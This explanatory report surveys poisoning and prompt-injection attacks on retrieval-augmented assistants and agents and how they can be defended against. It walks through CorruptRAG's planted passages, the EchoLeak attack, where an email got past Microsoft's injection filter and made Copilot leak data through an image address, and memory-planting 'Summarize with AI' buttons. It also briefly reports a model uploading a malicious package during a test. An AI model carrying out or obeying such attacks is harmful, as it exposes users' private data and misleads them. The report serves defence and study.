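All three headline figures come from systems that search once and then answer. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, May 2026) compared this ordinary design with three others. All four used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the Contriever retriever and the full Natural Questions corpus. Korn kept 921 questions for which at least one of the ten closest passages contained the right answer, and planted one document for each question.

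The ordinary system read ten passages and answered. The agentic system could choose its own searches, rephrase them and open individual documents until it had enough evidence. In the multi-agent system, ten copies of the model each read one passage and debated the answer, and another copy wrote the conclusion. The recursive language model received every passage from every article that a broad search found, typically about 2,600 passages. It wrote code to sort through them and called itself on selected parts.

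Korn measured attack success on the questions that each system had answered correctly without an attack. The fluent version of CorruptRAG succeeded on 81.9% of these questions against the ordinary system, 45.5% against the debating agents, 43.8% against the single agent and 24.4% against the recursive model.

These rates hide an important difference, because they include answers that mention both the true and the false answer without choosing. Over all 921 questions, the success rate against the debating agents was 51.9%, or 478 questions, but they gave a plainly wrong answer only 14 times. Nearly all the other "successes" must have been answers that left the matter open. Korn's counts allow the answers under attack to be sorted by type:

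| Design | Right without an attack | Right under attack | Wrong | Both answers, no choice | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.0% | 16.5% | 72.5% | 10.9% | 0.1% |
| Single agent | 92.4% | 51.5% | 29.3% | 18.2% | 1.0% |
| Debating agents | 56.6% | 26.9% | 1.5% | 52.2% | 19.4% |
| Recursive model | 91.5% | 69.1% | 29.2% | 1.5% | 0.2% |

The single agent and the recursive model were wrong equally often, but the recursive model gave more right answers where the agent remained undecided. The debating agents were almost never wrong under attack, but they were seldom useful, and even without an attack they failed to settle on an answer 41% of the time. These results are weak evidence about debate in general, because Korn's version differed from the original design, whose inventors reported much better results.

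Korn also planted plain false passages, written without trying to get them retrieved or to discredit other sources. The ordinary system retrieved these for about 61% of the questions, compared with nearly 100% for CorruptRAG. When it retrieved one for a question it could otherwise answer, the attack succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 15% for the single agent. An honest mistake in a company's files could have a similar effect.

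The agent lost much of its advantage when the planted text was crafted to mislead. CorruptRAG's overall success rate against the agent was 34.5 percentage points higher than that of the plain passages. To explain the gap, Korn compared the two attacks on questions where the system had retrieved both kinds of passage. About 30 of the points came from the wording and about 4 from more frequent retrieval. The attack's language about outdated sources or newer data also appeared in 63% of the agent's wrong answers, compared with 34% of the ordinary system's. Korn suggests that repeated searching exposes the model to more of the misleading language. A new search on the same question may also return the same planted passage.

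The recursive model may have resisted the attack because it compared passages carefully, or because the planted document was one of about 2,600 passages instead of one of ten. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The recursive model is also slow, taking a median of 79.5 seconds per question, compared with 11.0 for the agent and 6.4 for the ordinary system. The agent therefore improves on the ordinary system with little added time, but it still answered more than a quarter of the questions incorrectly under attack.

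The systems rarely told users that the sources conflicted. Korn used GPT-5-mini, the same model that ran all four systems, to classify the answers in separate calls. By checking a sample by hand, Korn found that the model overcounted answers that were both right and warned about a suspect source. The corrected estimates for such answers range from 3–4% for the ordinary system to 10–11% for the debating agents.

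### How realistic are the tests?

A success rate of 95% applies only after the attacker has placed a document in the corpus and a user has asked the targeted question, so it isn't the probability that a given company will suffer an attack. For example, if an attacker had a 10% chance of getting a document into the corpus, and there were a 20% chance that someone would ask the targeted question before the operator removed it, the overall chance of a false answer would be about 2%. The 10% and 20% are invented, and none of the experiments measured either probability.

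An attacker's chance of planting a document depends on the corpus. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could tamper with at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A company's private files are harder to reach, but employees can usually edit the internal wiki, and a company that indexes customer emails or suppliers' manuals lets outsiders add text to its corpus. If the company's system searches the open web, an attacker can publish a page there without any access to the company.

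The tests also assume that the attacker knows the question, but the attack may still work without its exact wording. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions, their attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 87%. The success rates of CorruptRAG's two versions fell from 97% to 91% and from 95% to 90%. An attacker who expects staff to ask about the refund deadline may therefore not need to predict their exact words.

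Users' questions are hard to predict, so some attacks target a whole topic. In their survey of 135 works on the security of retrieval-augmented systems, Xu and colleagues classify 31 of 64 attack papers as targeting unknown future questions or records the attacker has not yet identified. Only two of 56 defence papers and one of 15 evaluation papers address such attacks. A defence that works for 100 known questions may therefore be untested against the most realistic attacker for a busy chatbot.

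Factual quiz questions also differ from office work in that they have short answers. Korn found that, in every design, the attack succeeded more often on questions with short answers than on those with longer answers made of several parts. However, a language model has learned many of the answers in Natural Questions in training, which can sometimes help it resist a false passage, but it hasn't learned a company's refund policy. A private corpus may also contain only one document on the subject, leaving little to contradict a planted one. Because these differences have opposing effects, the published rates could be too high or too low for a real company.

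The model's instructions also matter. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which compared 13 attacks and seven defences, used a prompt that asks for a short answer based on the retrieved texts, with no explanation. A model that follows this prompt cannot warn that its sources disagree. A deployed assistant could instead be told to point out disagreements, though Korn left the effect of defensive prompts for later work.

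Newer models still seem vulnerable. In Korn's ordinary system, about 92% of GPT-5-mini's answers contained the attacker's answer, close to the 95% that Zhang and colleagues reported for the older GPT-4o-mini, although Korn's system read twice as many passages. Korn reports that the 2025 benchmark found Anthropic's Claude models markedly more resistant than others. None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, so their resistance to a well-crafted passage is unknown.

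### Who may write, and who may read

The most direct defence is to keep planted documents out. A company could let anyone edit its wiki but have the assistant answer questions about refunds only from a separate collection that two named employees maintain. An attacker would then have to deceive one of those employees or take over their account. This protection does not depend on how persuasive the false text is or how many copies the attacker can write.

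Reviewing documents before they enter the collection takes people's time, and the assistant may lack recent information until the review is done. Review becomes impractical if the collection takes in thousands of messages a day. A reviewer can also miss a plausible error, and an insider with permission to write can still plant a document. Signatures can help establish where a document came from, but not whether its content is true.

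Xu and colleagues count 42 of 64 attack papers that describe poisoning the corpus before retrieval, but only four of 56 defence papers that propose acting mainly at that stage, for instance by checking a document's origin or repairing a corrupted collection. Write controls may have fewer papers because they look like ordinary administration, which is harder to publish and to compare on a benchmark. The lack of papers doesn't mean that these controls work badly, but it does mean that, unlike filters, they have no measured success rate.

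Limits on reading mainly protect confidential documents. If an assistant searches both the staff handbook and the salary records, the system should check the user's permissions before it retrieves a salary record. Once the record is in the prompt, keeping it out of the answer depends entirely on the model. Of the 64 attack papers, 16 study attacks that try to extract private content or find out whether a certain document is in the corpus.

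The same permissions can limit the damage from a planted document. If only the sales team can read a folder, a false document in it cannot change the answers that the finance team receives. The protection disappears if any employee can share a file with the whole company, because the attacker can then share the false one. An operator therefore has to control who can make a document widely readable as well as who can create one.

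### Filters

Simple filters look for signs that a text is abnormal, and well-written false passages show few. One such filter uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Zou and colleagues found that this filter could catch most planted passages only by also rejecting a large share of the genuine ones. Removing exact duplicates had no effect on their attack, because a language model had written each of the five planted texts separately.

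The 2025 benchmark also suggests this. Korn reports that perplexity filtering had no effect on CorruptRAG, and that rephrasing the question lowered its success rate only from 88% to 83%. InstructRAG, which asks the model to explain how each document bears on the answer, lowered it by 26 percentage points. Five of the seven defences lowered it by less than 58 points, the difference Korn found between the ordinary system and the recursive model. This comparison is rough because it is between two experiments with different models and questions, but it suggests that an operator should consider the system's design before adding a filter.

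Other defences compare the retrieved passages with what the model learned in training. This can work well for public facts. If five sources and the model's training all point to 1931 as the year a museum opened, a lone passage that says 1951 looks doubtful. But the approach helps little with a company's internal policies, which the model did not learn in training.

### A vote over ten passages

Another approach is to stop the planted passage from influencing how the model reads the others. In RobustRAG, a method from 2024, the language model answers the question separately from each passage, and a program then combines the answers. The planted passage can still produce one false answer, but it cannot make the model dismiss the other nine passages as outdated, because the model never reads them together.

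The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote, which produces the true answer only when more passages support it than support the false one. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages about the museum, and an attacker has planted three that give the date as 1951. If five of the seven genuine passages give 1931 and two give no date, the true answer wins by five votes to three. If only two genuine passages give 1931 and five give no date, the false answer wins by three to two.

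The planted passages also push others off the list. Before the attack, the system would have retrieved ten genuine passages, and the three that dropped out might all have said 1931. Write *c* for the number of the original ten that state the true answer and *p* for the number of planted passages. In the worst case, *c* − *p* votes for the true answer remain against *p* for the false one. If no genuine passage supports the false answer, the true one is certain to win when

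$$c-p>p,\quad\text{that is,}\quad c>2p$$

To guarantee that the true answer wins the vote against three planted passages, at least seven of the original ten must state it. This is a simple example of a certified bound. As long as there are no more than *p* planted passages, the bound holds whatever they say, even if the attacker knows exactly how the vote works.

Many questions will not meet the bound. If the system retrieves five passages and the attacker plants one, the bound requires at least three of the original five to state the true answer. For most of the 50 questions that Zhang and colleagues checked, fewer than three did. The true answer could still win some of those votes, because the planted passage may displace one that did not state it, but the bound would not guarantee this.

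Reading passages separately also makes some questions harder to answer. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested RobustRAG on three small open language models without any attack. It lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points on Natural Questions and by 16 to 21 points on HotpotQA, where a question may require combining facts from two passages. A model that reads each passage alone can't easily do this. The model also has to run once for every passage, which raised the average time per question on Natural Questions from 0.49 to 3.15 seconds.

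A vote among passages can count the same source several times, because one person can write several documents and the system may split a long document into many passages. Limiting each author or publisher to one vote would make the attack harder, provided the system can tell who wrote what.

### RAGSentinel and its guarantee

Quan and colleagues published a faster method, RAGSentinel, in August 2026. It uses a second, smaller model to measure the effect of each retrieved passage. It first gives this model the question alone and records the numbers that represent the model's internal state. It then adds each passage in turn and records how the numbers change. Subtracting the average change removes what the passages have in common, such as the topic. The remaining change for each passage should reflect the answer it supports.

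RAGSentinel then finds the centre of the group using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the passages. A few extreme passages can pull an ordinary average towards them, but the geometric median stays near the majority as long as fewer than half of the passages are planted. RAGSentinel drops passages that lie far from this centre or from their nearest neighbours, and gives the language model at most half of the retrieved passages.

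The accompanying theorem states that, under certain assumptions, none of the remaining passages is planted. These assumptions include that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are planted, and that the genuine passages lie close together and the planted ones far from them. An operator can't check these assumptions for a real question without already knowing which passages are false.

The distance that the theorem requires turns out to be very large. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two genuine passages, and *g* the distance between the average genuine passage and the average planted one. Because the method subtracts the overall average, the centre of the genuine passages ends up at a distance of *g* × *k*′/*k* from zero. The theorem requires this distance to be greater than Δ × *k*/(*k* − 2*k*′). Together these give

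$$g>\frac{k^2}{k'(k-2k')}\,\Delta$$

With ten retrieved passages, *g* must be more than 12.5 times Δ if one is planted, and more than 8.3 times Δ if two or three are. Genuine passages on the same question will often vary too much to meet this condition, since some state the answer and others only mention the subject. In one of the team's examples, the filter removed a genuine but incomplete passage as an outlier. The theorem explains why the method can work, but it probably guarantees little about an ordinary search, and the measured results are better evidence.

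Those results are good when one of ten passages is planted. Across three question sets, three language models and three kinds of attack, the attacker's success rate was never above 11%. Without a defence, the PoisonedRAG attack alone succeeded for 32% to 61% of the questions. The following figures are for Natural Questions and that attack. The accuracy and success rates come from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B:

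| Defence | Right without an attack | Right under attack | Attack success | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 56% | 38% | 0.49 |
| InstructRAG | 86% | 66% | 31% | 0.89 |
| CrAM | 75% | 64% | 29% | 1.22 |
| AstuteRAG | 80% | 71% | 14% | 2.29 |
| TrustRAG | 81% | 80% | 9% | 2.80 |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 68% | 6% | 3.15 |
| RAGSentinel | 71% | 68% | 3% | 0.99 |

RAGSentinel has the lowest attack success rate in the table, but TrustRAG gives more right answers, both with and without an attack. The other two language models showed the same trade-off under this attack. TrustRAG removes suspicious clusters of passages, then compares the rest with what the model learned in training. For a medical service, where a planted falsehood could be dangerous, RAGSentinel might be the better choice even though it gives fewer right answers. A company that is mostly worried about mistakes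 and gaps in its own files might prefer TrustRAG, if the model learned enough about the subject in training for the method to work.

The accuracy lost to RAGSentinel also varies with the language model. On MS-MARCO without an attack, Mistral-7B lost no accuracy, but Llama's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%. The filter discards half the passages, which will sometimes include those containing the answer. An operator therefore needs to test it with its own model and documents before relying on the published averages.

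Protection weakens as the number of planted passages grows. When two of ten passages were planted, the attack success rate stayed below 14%. With four or more, wrong answers outnumbered right ones, and with five, accuracy on Natural Questions was only 31%. An attacker who can plant one document can often plant five unless something else prevents it, so Quan and colleagues recommend combining the filter with control over the corpus and continued monitoring.

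The team also tested RAGSentinel against attackers who knew how it works. For each question, these attackers generated 50 false passages, simulated the defence and planted the passage most likely to get through. On HotpotQA this raised the success rate only from 8% to at most 11%. The result is more impressive because the simulation used the same measuring model that RAGSentinel uses by default. But choosing among 50 finished texts is a weak attack. Someone with access to the measuring model could keep revising a single text until it looked genuine, and the team did not test this.

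A more immediate gap is that the experiments did not test CorruptRAG, which was far more effective with one planted text than the attack in the table. The RAGSentinel filter might stop it, since it checks each passage before the language model reads any claims about outdated sources.

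## What happens when agents draw on the open web, shared memory and tool registries?

Anyone can publish on the open web, whereas a company can control who adds documents to its own files. Chatbots' answers already draw on pages from Russian propaganda sites and from companies with something to sell. Audits have found propaganda in 5% to about 70% of answers, and the results vary largely because the audits asked different questions and counted different things as failures. Planted text can also make an agent act, for example by sending private data to an attacker. The newest models resist nearly all such attempts in tests, but an attacker can try many times. The safest restrictions therefore limit what an agent can do after it reads text from a stranger, which also makes the agent less useful.

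### Web search results

To influence an agent through the web, a publisher needs a page that a search engine will index and rank. The agent writes its own queries and chooses which results to open, so neither the user nor the operator has approved the source. One page can rank well for many questions on the same topic, so the publisher doesn't have to guess the exact question. A comment on a popular forum thread may be enough, since the agent can read the comments too.

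The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) report in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. They work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, and concluded that the articles are aimed more at AI systems than at people. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the sites.

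NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 of the network's false stories, and they repeated the stories in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard did not publish its questions. The Al Jazeera opinion article *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* objects that two-thirds of the questions were designed to provoke falsehoods or presented them as facts. It adds that NewsGuard counted answers as disinformation even if they warned that the claim was unverified. The 33% is therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary users see chatbots repeat these stories.

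A test the following month produced a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for 416 answers in total. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the site to support the claim.

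The team attributes these citations to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources have hardly covered. Ten of the 13 questions concerned obscure claims, and the 320 answers to them contained all 34 citations. The other three concerned claims that major news outlets had already debunked, and the 96 answers to them contained none. At the rate found for the obscure claims, they would have contained about ten.

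The pattern fits the explanation, but the sample is small. The 96 answers came from repeating only three questions, and almost all the citations came from one chatbot, Copilot. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but hardly ever cited the network, so most of the falsehoods in this test can't be traced to Pravda sites by their citations.

Data voids and deliberate planting are also compatible explanations, as an article in Ridl argues. A planted page works best where no other page contradicts it, and a propagandist can create such a topic by inventing an event. The publisher's intentions can therefore explain why a page exists even when a data void explains why a chatbot found it. How often real users ask about such topics is still disputed, and none of these audits measured it.

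### What the 2026 audits add

Models repeat false or contested claims at high rates when researchers ask only about data voids. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) assesses the risk that websites spread disinformation. Its paper *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Claude repeated a false or contested claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral in 71%.

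These figures include answers that repeated a claim in order to question it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. Answers to the same question could also vary. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral sometimes said there was no evidence of it and sometimes stated it as fact.

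Chatbots did better on false stories that fact-checkers had already examined. NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 falsehoods that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025 (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). They asked each chatbot a neutral question and a leading question about each falsehood, and the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time.

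NPR also checked what a user would have found with an ordinary search engine. It counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Even by this lenient standard, search engines failed more often than chatbots, which were counted as failing when they did not challenge a story at all. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the ordinary links. Someone who switches from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore see less propaganda, even though the chatbot sometimes repeats it.

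*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a test in which the British think tank Demos used 50 claims from a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner Group. Five models endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6% of their answers. In another 30.9%, they discussed the topic without telling the user that a sanctioned organisation was involved. OpenAI replied that its model in the test had since been retired and had never been available in ChatGPT. In a critical blog post, *Haversack of RAG*, flyingpenguin accepts that models go along with leading questions about one time in six, but argues that Demos did not show that Russia had designed the sites for AI systems.

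| Audit | Questions about | Failures | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 stories from the Pravda network | 33% | Repeating the story, reportedly even with a warning |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 claims, ten of them obscure | 5% | Supporting the claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned organisation | 16.6% | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate |
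| NPR, July 2026 | 15 recent stories that NewsGuard had fact-checked | About 25% | Anything short of a clear debunking |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 70–71% | Repeating the claim, even with a warning |

The audits can't establish a trend, because the models, questions and definitions changed between them. But they all found that chatbots perform worse when reliable pages are scarce. NPR cites a working paper with the same finding by Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich.

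### Buying a recommendation

Companies use similar methods to sell products. The trade calls this generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing or editing web content so that AI systems will retrieve and cite it. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller counts more than 50 GEO companies worldwide. Much of their work is presumably harmless, such as writing clear product pages, but some of it involves making things up.

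The blogger aritang recounts an undercover investigation in China in which an industry insider made up a smart wristband called the Apollo-9 and used a program called Liqing to write and publish an article about it. Two hours later, a major Chinese AI model described the wristband in detail and cited the article. Within three days he had published 11 articles, including eight "expert reviews" and two "industry rankings". When he asked AI models to recommend a health wristband, two major platforms featured the Apollo-9.

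The first result is another data void, since nobody else had written about a product that did not exist. The second is more worrying, because plenty of reliable pages discuss real wristbands and the fake one still appeared among the recommendations. But this is only one demonstration, and the account omits how many platforms did not recommend the wristband. According to The Cipher Brief, Liqing and similar tools cost between about $520 and $4,765 for three months, and one provider said it had served more than 200 clients.

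### An agent's memory

A false note in an agent's memory can affect every later conversation, whereas a false web page affects an answer only when the agent retrieves it. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant notes in assistants' memory through buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" on their websites. Clicking the button opens the visitor's own AI assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary of the page but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

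Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 legitimate businesses in fields including health, finance and law. One sold security products. Some may have used CiteMET, a free software package that supplies the code for such buttons. Its promoters call this kind of tool a "growth hack".

Microsoft counted attempts to change an assistant's memory but does not report how many succeeded. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The evidence shows that companies make such attempts, but not how many recommendations they have changed.

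Unlike a poisoned web page, these buttons put the planted instruction in the box where the user types, so the assistant has good reason to treat it as the user's own request. A filter that looks for instructions in retrieved pages would miss it. If several people or agents share one memory, a single careless click could affect all of them.

Most assistants let users inspect and delete stored memories, but few people will look unless they already suspect something. Showing users each new memory before saving it would be a better safeguard. They could easily reject "Remember this shop as the best source for financial advice" if they saw it on its own.

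### When retrieved text triggers an action

Indirect prompt injection can change an agent's actions as well as its answers. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files, had a flaw that meant an attacker could steal data this way by sending one email. The security company Aim Labs discovered the flaw and named it EchoLeak.

The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions worded so that Microsoft's filter for such attacks did not recognise them. When the employee later asked Copilot a question on a related subject, the search retrieved the email together with internal documents. The model then followed the instructions and put private information into the web address of an image. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker. The employee didn't need to click on anything or even open the email. *EchoLeak*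 (Reddy and Gujral) explains that the attack also had to get round a safeguard that removes outside links.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, but Microsoft said nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

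Ordinary access permissions did not help, because the employee was entitled to read the stolen documents and Copilot searched on the employee's behalf. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) says such attacks need three things: private data, text from an untrusted source and a way to send data out. Removing any one would have stopped EchoLeak. For instance, if Copilot had been unable to display images from outside addresses, the model could have followed the attacker's instructions without leaking any data.

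### How well do models resist?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the scenarios and on several model families, so an attacker may be able to reuse a successful one.

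A low success rate per attempt can add up over many attempts, much as false matches do in a large face gallery. By the same formula, 200 independent attempts at 0.5% each give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios resist every attack while others fail early. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 as it operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The formula would predict near-certain success after 25. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

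Models quickly became better at resisting attacks during 2026. In July, Anthropic reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. That is a strong result, but if the scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

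Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. An operator can't assume that each new model will be safer in every respect, and an agent that reads thousands of pages a day will meet many more injection attempts than a benchmark contains.

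### Tool marketplaces

An agent reads a description of each connected tool to decide when and how to use it, and that description can contain hidden instructions. A weather tool's description might include an instruction to read a password file and send its contents along with the city's name. The user may see only the tool's name and the weather forecast. Other extensions, often called skills, combine written instructions with code that the agent runs.

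Koi Security, a security firm, checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and reported in February 2026 that 341 were malicious. That is 12% of the marketplace, but 335 of the 341 belonged to one campaign, which tried to make users install password-stealing software. Without that campaign, the share would have been about 0.2%. One attacker can therefore sharply raise the malicious share of an open marketplace in a short time, so the share measured in one month may be a poor guide to the next.

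Careless code is more common than malicious code. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) analysed 31,132 skills from two marketplaces and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1%. About 5.2% had serious flaws that suggested malicious intent. An automated scanner identified the flaws, and it will have raised some false alarms and missed some real problems. A malicious skill can steal data as soon as the agent runs it, while a vulnerability does no harm until someone exploits it.

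### Software packages

Coding agents often install packages of ready-made software from public repositories such as npm. A package's code then runs with whatever access the agent has. In September 2025, Koi Security found that an npm package called postmark-mcp was stealing emails. The package let agents send messages through Postmark, an email service, but Postmark had not published it. The first 15 versions worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent its developer a hidden copy of every email.

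Agents can also request packages that don't exist. Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 language models write 576,000 code samples. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named and 21.7% of those that open models named did not exist. An attacker can register an invented name and wait for a model to suggest it again. The tested models are now old, and current ones probably invent fewer names, but an attacker needs only one name that models suggest repeatedly.

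Agents can also add malicious material to the public sources they draw on. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public repository during a cybersecurity test.

### Approved source lists

The developer of an agent can limit its searches to approved websites. This would keep out the Pravda network and most planted product reviews, but also local newspapers, small specialist sites and anything the list's authors had not heard of. Mike Caulfield, a researcher on digital literacy, told NPR that he had seen conspiracy theories whose only refutation was in Turkish. An agent limited to well-known English sites would have missed those refutations.

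An exclusion list, which blocks known bad sites and allows the rest, has fewer drawbacks but may achieve little. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other. Blocking a site does not remove its claims from other sites, and the claims may have spread to sites that were not on the list. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

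Someone also has to maintain the list. NewsGuard and GDI already rate websites and would benefit if AI companies bought their ratings. Governments could also supply lists, but a government might use one to suppress its critics. Legal bans do not automatically change what a chatbot retrieves. The EU blocked the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022. In September 2026, Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still gave users access to sanctioned Russian outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

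Approved lists suit narrow tasks best. An agent that answers questions about tax can search only the tax authority's website and lose little. Even then, the developer should check whether an approved site carries comments or other material from users. Microsoft warns that an assistant may treat this material as being as reliable as the site itself.

### Registry review, signing and pinned versions

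A marketplace operator can review each tool before listing it. Review would probably have caught the ClawHub campaign, because hundreds of skills used much the same trick. But review delays new tools and costs money, which is hard on a free marketplace run by a few people. It also has to cover every update, since a reviewer who checked the first version of postmark-mcp would have found nothing wrong.

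Signing lets users verify who published a package and that nobody has altered it since. A user who checked for Postmark's signature would have seen that Postmark had not published the package. But a signature doesn't show that the code is safe, and an unknown developer can sign a malicious package. The registry has to run the signing system, and the agent's software has to reject packages from unexpected publishers, because people rarely check signatures by hand.

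Pinning a version means the agent installs the version someone has approved and ignores later ones. A company that had pinned version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp would have kept its emails private. It would also have missed any security fixes in later versions, so someone has to review updates and change the pinned version. The company that runs the agent can pin versions without waiting for a registry to act. If a tool runs on someone else's server, the company can store a fingerprint of the tool's description and block the tool if the description changes, but it can't detect changes to the tool's code.

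### Separating data from instructions

Microsoft uses two methods to keep retrieved text from acting as a command, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. It adds little overhead, but it depends on the model following the marking. FIDES uses ordinary software to control how information flows through the agent. The software labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and tracks those labels while the agent works. If untrusted text has influenced a request to send private data, the software blocks the request, however persuasive the text was.

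This second approach gives a firmer guarantee, but it can block legitimate work. Suppose a user asks an agent to read a supplier's email and pay the attached invoice. The payment has to depend on text from outside, which the rule is meant to prevent. The developer can allow an exception for known suppliers, but attackers can exploit each exception. The developer has to build the controls, and the organisation using the agent has to decide which data is private and which sources to trust.

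Neither method detects a false statement. An agent that ignores every command on a web page can still rely on the page's claim that the Apollo-9 is the best wristband on the market.

### Confirmation before consequential actions

An agent can ask its user for approval before it sends an email, spends money or installs software. This slows the agent, and a user who has to approve dozens of harmless steps may begin to approve everything. The developer therefore has to choose which actions need approval, and can easily overlook one. In EchoLeak, for example, the step that sent out the data was displaying an image, which looks harmless.

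Confirmation works well when the user knows more than the agent. A user can tell that they never asked to pay a stranger, or that they don't trust a particular company as a source. But if an agent asks whether to install version 1.0.16 of an email tool, most users have no way to judge. In such cases, asking shifts responsibility to the user without making anyone safer, and a pinned version would protect them better.

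## What can provenance records and publishers' permissions establish?

A provenance record is information about where an item came from, who made or changed it, and when. A record with a valid digital signature can establish who issued a document and whether anyone has changed it since. It can't establish that the document is true or that an AI company may use it. Few images on the web carry signed records, and most upload routes remove them. Publishers' permissions are also weak, because they are mostly set out in a file that crawlers are free to ignore, and the main proposed replacement for that file has no category for AI answers.

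### A signed notice and an unsigned post

Suppose a town council publishes a signed notice that its swimming pool opens at 8 a.m., but the clerk copied last year's timetable and the pool now opens at 9. A swimmer who found the doors locked posts the correct time on a forum, unsigned and under a nickname, so nobody can tell who wrote it. The signature on the notice shows that the council issued it and that nobody has altered it, but not that the time is correct. An assistant that trusts only signed documents will tell people that the pool opens at 8.

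It is easy to confuse who issued an item, whether it has changed, whether it is true, and whether a system may use it. The council's signature establishes the first two. Someone has to check the pool to establish whether the item is true because, as *Beyond the Document* (2026) notes, a signature authenticates the signed statement and not the facts in it. Whether a system may use the item depends on copyright, licences and the website's terms, and the swimmer may hold rights in the post even though it is anonymous.

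Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) report in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI-generated image as if it were a photograph. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one checking tool still reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

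### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Changing "8 a.m." to "9 a.m." in a file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as the original. An operator who stores a document's hash at intake can detect any later change by computing the hash again. But anyone can compute a hash, so it doesn't identify the author.

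A signature adds the issuer. The council creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. For a document *m* with hash *H*(*m*), it computes a signature

$$s=\mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}},\,H(m))$$

and publishes *s* with the document. A reader who receives a document *m*′ computes its hash and runs the check

$$\mathrm{Verify}(k_{\text{public}},\,H(m'),\,s)$$

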